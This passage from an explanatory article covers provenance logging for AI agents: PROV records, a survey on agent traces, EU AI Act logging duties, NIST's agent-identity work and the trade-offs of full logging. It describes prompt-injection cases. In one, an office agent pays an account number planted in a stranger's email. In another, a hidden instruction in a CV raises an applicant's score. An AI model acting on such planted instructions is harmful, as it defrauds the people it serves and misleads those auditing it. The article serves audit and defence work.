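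An OpenTelemetry trace with content capture turned on supplies most of the information for the second and third lines. To fill in the first, the mail tool would have to pass on the sender separately from the message. To fill in the fourth, the software would need to label data by source, as CaMeL does, or at least search everything the agent had read for the account number.

A PROV record could also represent Dana's message as two entities, one attributed to her and one to her extension. But the browser or the extension would first have to report the added line, and a malicious extension wouldn't report it.

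The notation can therefore be used to record who wrote what, but not to verify it. Anyone able to write to the log could add a line attributing the stranger's email to Hallam Print. Even if the recorded author is correct, "actedOnBehalfOf" shows only whom the agent was working for, not whether Dana allowed this payment.

### Influence and support in a trace

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, published in June 2026, builds on PROV to compare research on recording what agents do. The survey distinguishes what influenced an outcome from what supports it. In Dana's case, the stranger's email influenced the payment but was not a good reason to believe that Hallam Print had changed banks. The firm's ledger would have supported the correct account number even if the model had never read the ledger.

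A log can mislead if it doesn't separate what the model read from what justifies its action. If it lists every document the model read as "evidence", the stranger's email appears to justify the payment. If it lists only documents that justify the action, it omits the email. The survey therefore uses one graph to record what happened during a run and derives a second view from it to show what supports the action. It also does not treat order as a link. The agent read the stranger's email before it paid, but that alone doesn't establish that the payment depended on the email.

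The survey also sorts links by how they came into the record:

- Instrumented links come directly from the software, such as the fact that a model call used a certain file.
- Inferred links are judgements that a person or model makes afterwards, including most claims about cause.
- Declared links are the agent's own reports, such as a citation, and are the weakest.

Any log would benefit from a field showing how each source was identified. "The payment came from the March invoice" deserves much more confidence if the software traced the number to that invoice than if the agent merely cited it, and a single accuracy score for the whole trace would hide that difference.

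The researchers began with 15 works they considered central, including W3C's PROV and AgentDojo. They followed citations backwards and forwards until no new work met their criteria. The final set of 71 works comprises 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and three standards or specifications. To qualify, a work had to record, connect, restrict or evaluate the intermediate steps of a run, or supply a foundation for work that did.

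They found three gaps. The first is that few systems record detailed provenance and use it for several purposes, such as blocking unsafe actions, finding faults and supporting audits. A firm may end up with one product that stops a bad payment and another that explains it, with no shared record. Microsoft's Agent Framework partly closes this gap by saving its labels and policy decisions for each tool call.

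Second, no benchmark in their catalogue tests the whole chain of provenance. Existing tests tend to cover one part, such as whether a source supports a claim or whether an agent resists a planted instruction. So Dana's firm can't look up how reliably a product would trace an account number from an email, through a memory note, to a payment.

The third gap is in protecting the log itself from edits. The survey distinguishes ordinary logs from tamper-evident logs, which reveal later changes, and attested logs, which somebody vouches for. The descriptions of the logging and provenance systems it reviewed mentioned neither protection. The person who checks a log often works for a different organisation from the one that keeps it. If the maker of Dana's office agent holds the only log, her firm has to trust the maker not to edit an embarrassing entry.

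Such protection is technically possible, since MemLineage already protects its memory entries this way. But tamper-evidence protects an entry only after the software writes it, so the firm would still need signed records between intermediaries to discover that a router had changed a reply.

The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed relevant works and that a different set of starting papers might have produced different results. They also acknowledge that no second person independently checked their coding, and they report no measure of agreement. The unrefereed works are concentrated in logging and in controls that act during a run, the areas where the researchers see the sharpest gaps.

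The three findings also rest on different evidence. The benchmark gap comes from applying a fixed rule to a catalogue of 25 entries, so others can check it. The table of systems lists only each system's main use, so it supports a claim of limited integration and nothing stronger. The finding that protected logs are scarce rests on system descriptions that don't mention them, but a system could have protected logs that nobody described. This seems a fair reason to ask suppliers about protected logs, but not to assume that they have none.

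### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to two groups of high-risk systems. The first covers sensitive uses listed in the Act, including recruitment and decisions about a person's creditworthiness. The second covers AI in certain regulated products, for example as a safety component in a lift. Under the 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, the duties apply to the first group from 2 December 2027 and to the second from 2 August 2028.

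These rules probably don't cover Dana's office agent, because paying a supplier's invoice is not on the list. They probably would cover it if the firm used it to rank job applicants.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. It must also help the provider (broadly, the company that supplies the system) monitor it after sale, and help the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation.

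Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the supplier runs an agent on its own servers, the deployer may control very little of the log and would need a contract that gives it access.

Could a log comply without recording who wrote the instructions? Suppose David C's recruitment system processes the CV with a hidden instruction, and the log contains the time, the model's version, the applicant's number, the score and the recruiter who reviewed it.

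The wording of Article 12 gives the supplier a decent defence, because it refers to events, not prompts or authors. Its most detailed requirements apply to certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Logs for these systems must record when the system was used, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result, but even they need not record who wrote the system's instructions.

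The counterargument is that this log would not serve its purpose. A hidden instruction that raises an applicant's score is surely a situation that may present a risk, but the log would not help anyone find it. The recruiter would see a high score with an ordinary time and version number.

A log that doesn't record authors could therefore probably comply when the system reads only text that its provider controls. The argument for compliance is much weaker when an agent reads documents from strangers. Even then, the law may not require the log to identify the author of each sentence. If the log linked to the CV, the applicant who submitted it and the exact version the model read, an investigator could find the hidden line. The Act's wording allows both readings, so technical standards or a regulator may eventually settle the point.

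The six-month minimum is also a poor fit for agents with memory. If the model writes a false note in January and makes a payment based on it in September, the firm may lawfully have deleted the January log, leaving no record of where the note came from. Keeping the logs that show a note's origin for as long as the note itself would solve this, whether or not the law requires it.

### NIST's work on agent identity

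In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organisations could identify AI agents, control what they may do and link their actions to the people they act for. The centre was proposing a demonstration project and inviting comments, so the paper doesn't require organisations to keep logs.

The possible topics include tracking the provenance of prompts and other input data, so that decisions about risk and access can take it into account. Provenance belongs there because a log entry can be accurate and still omit the source of an instruction. Suppose the firm's log reads "office agent, acting for Dana, paid 412 euros". The entry is correct, but it omits the stranger whose email supplied the account number.

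The concept paper raises the subject of tracing where instructions come from but doesn't specify how to do it. Identity standards have long dealt with who may use a system, but a prompt can contain text from a dozen people, most of whom never log in. A useful standard would have to describe the parts of a prompt as well as the account that sent it.

### The case against recording everything

OpenTelemetry has good reasons to make recording prompts and replies opt-in. It warns that they are likely to contain personal information, and also cites storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules. Dana's agent reads the firm's mail, so a complete log of its work would include colleagues' sick notes, customers' complaints and anything else that turned up in a search for an invoice.

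Developers may have a different objection to disclosing system prompts. They may have spent months on the wording, or may have included fraud checks that would stop working if outsiders could read them. Giving a customer the full context would reveal the developer's trade secrets as well as its mistakes.

Storage cost is a more manageable problem. Suppose an agent makes 20 model calls per task, each with 300 kilobytes of text (about 50,000 English words), and handles 1,000 tasks a day. Saving every context produces 6 gigabytes a day, or about 1.1 terabytes in six months. Most of this is repeated text, because each call includes the earlier text again. If nearly all the text is the same in every call, saving it once per task and referring to it in later records would reduce the six-month total to around 55 gigabytes.

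Security teams reasonably worry most about theft. A log of everything an agent read puts the useful parts of many mailboxes and folders in one place. It may also contain passwords and keys, as the traffic through the researchers' decoy routers did. A thief who couldn't get into the firm's payroll system might find the payroll figures in the agent's log.

#### Keeping hashes instead of text

One answer is to save a hash of each passage, with its source, author and time, and leave the passage where it was. If the stranger's email is still in the mailbox, an investigator can hash it again and prove that it is the version the model read. A developer could do the same with a system prompt, so that the log would show Dana's firm that version 14 applied without revealing the wording.

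An investigator who has only a hash can't recover a deleted email, tell what an unknown passage meant, or rerun the model on the original text. Short values can also be guessed from a plain hash. If the log contains one for an invoice amount, anyone can hash every amount up to 10,000 euros and see which one matches. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents this, but somebody has to guard the key. If the developer keeps its prompt secret, the firm can use the hash to confirm which version was in use but can't judge whether that version caused the problem.

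#### Restricting who can read the text

The second answer is to keep the text but store it separately. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern. The ordinary trace contains a reference to the text, which has its own access rules. An engineer can then see that the payment tool was slow without reading anyone's mail. If a payment is disputed, the firm might require two people to approve access to the text, and log that access too.

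Restricting access slows repairs, because somebody trying to fix a fault at night has to wait for permission. Dana may also not be allowed to see the record of her own request, and the stored logs remain a target for theft. The most serious problem is the power it gives to whoever grants access. If the agent's supplier controls the store, the supplier can decide whether a customer sees evidence against the supplier. Depositing a hash of each day's log with an independent party would reveal later edits, though the supplier could still refuse to show the text.

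#### Deleting the text early

Short retention limits what a thief can take and what a curious employee can read. If the firm deletes full contexts after 30 days, a break-in exposes one month of work instead of several years.

Deleting the text after 30 days means losing the evidence for any case that comes to light later. Hallam Print might wait six weeks before asking about an unpaid invoice, and by then the firm would have lost the text that explained it. In the EU, logs from high-risk systems must also be kept for at least six months, so the whole log can't be deleted after 30 days, although Article 12 doesn't require every log to contain the full text.

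The firm can choose different settings for different kinds of work. It could delete the full text of routine searches after a month and keep hashes and source fields for a year. For a payment, a deletion or a shared file, it could keep the values in the tool call, the source of each value, the passages that supplied the values, and the approval until the dispute period ends. The firm would then keep the stranger's email and the account number in it, but delete the sick notes from the same search within a month. When the payment goes through, the firm would have to choose which passages to keep before anyone knows that something is wrong, so it could still discard a memory note that later turns out to matter.
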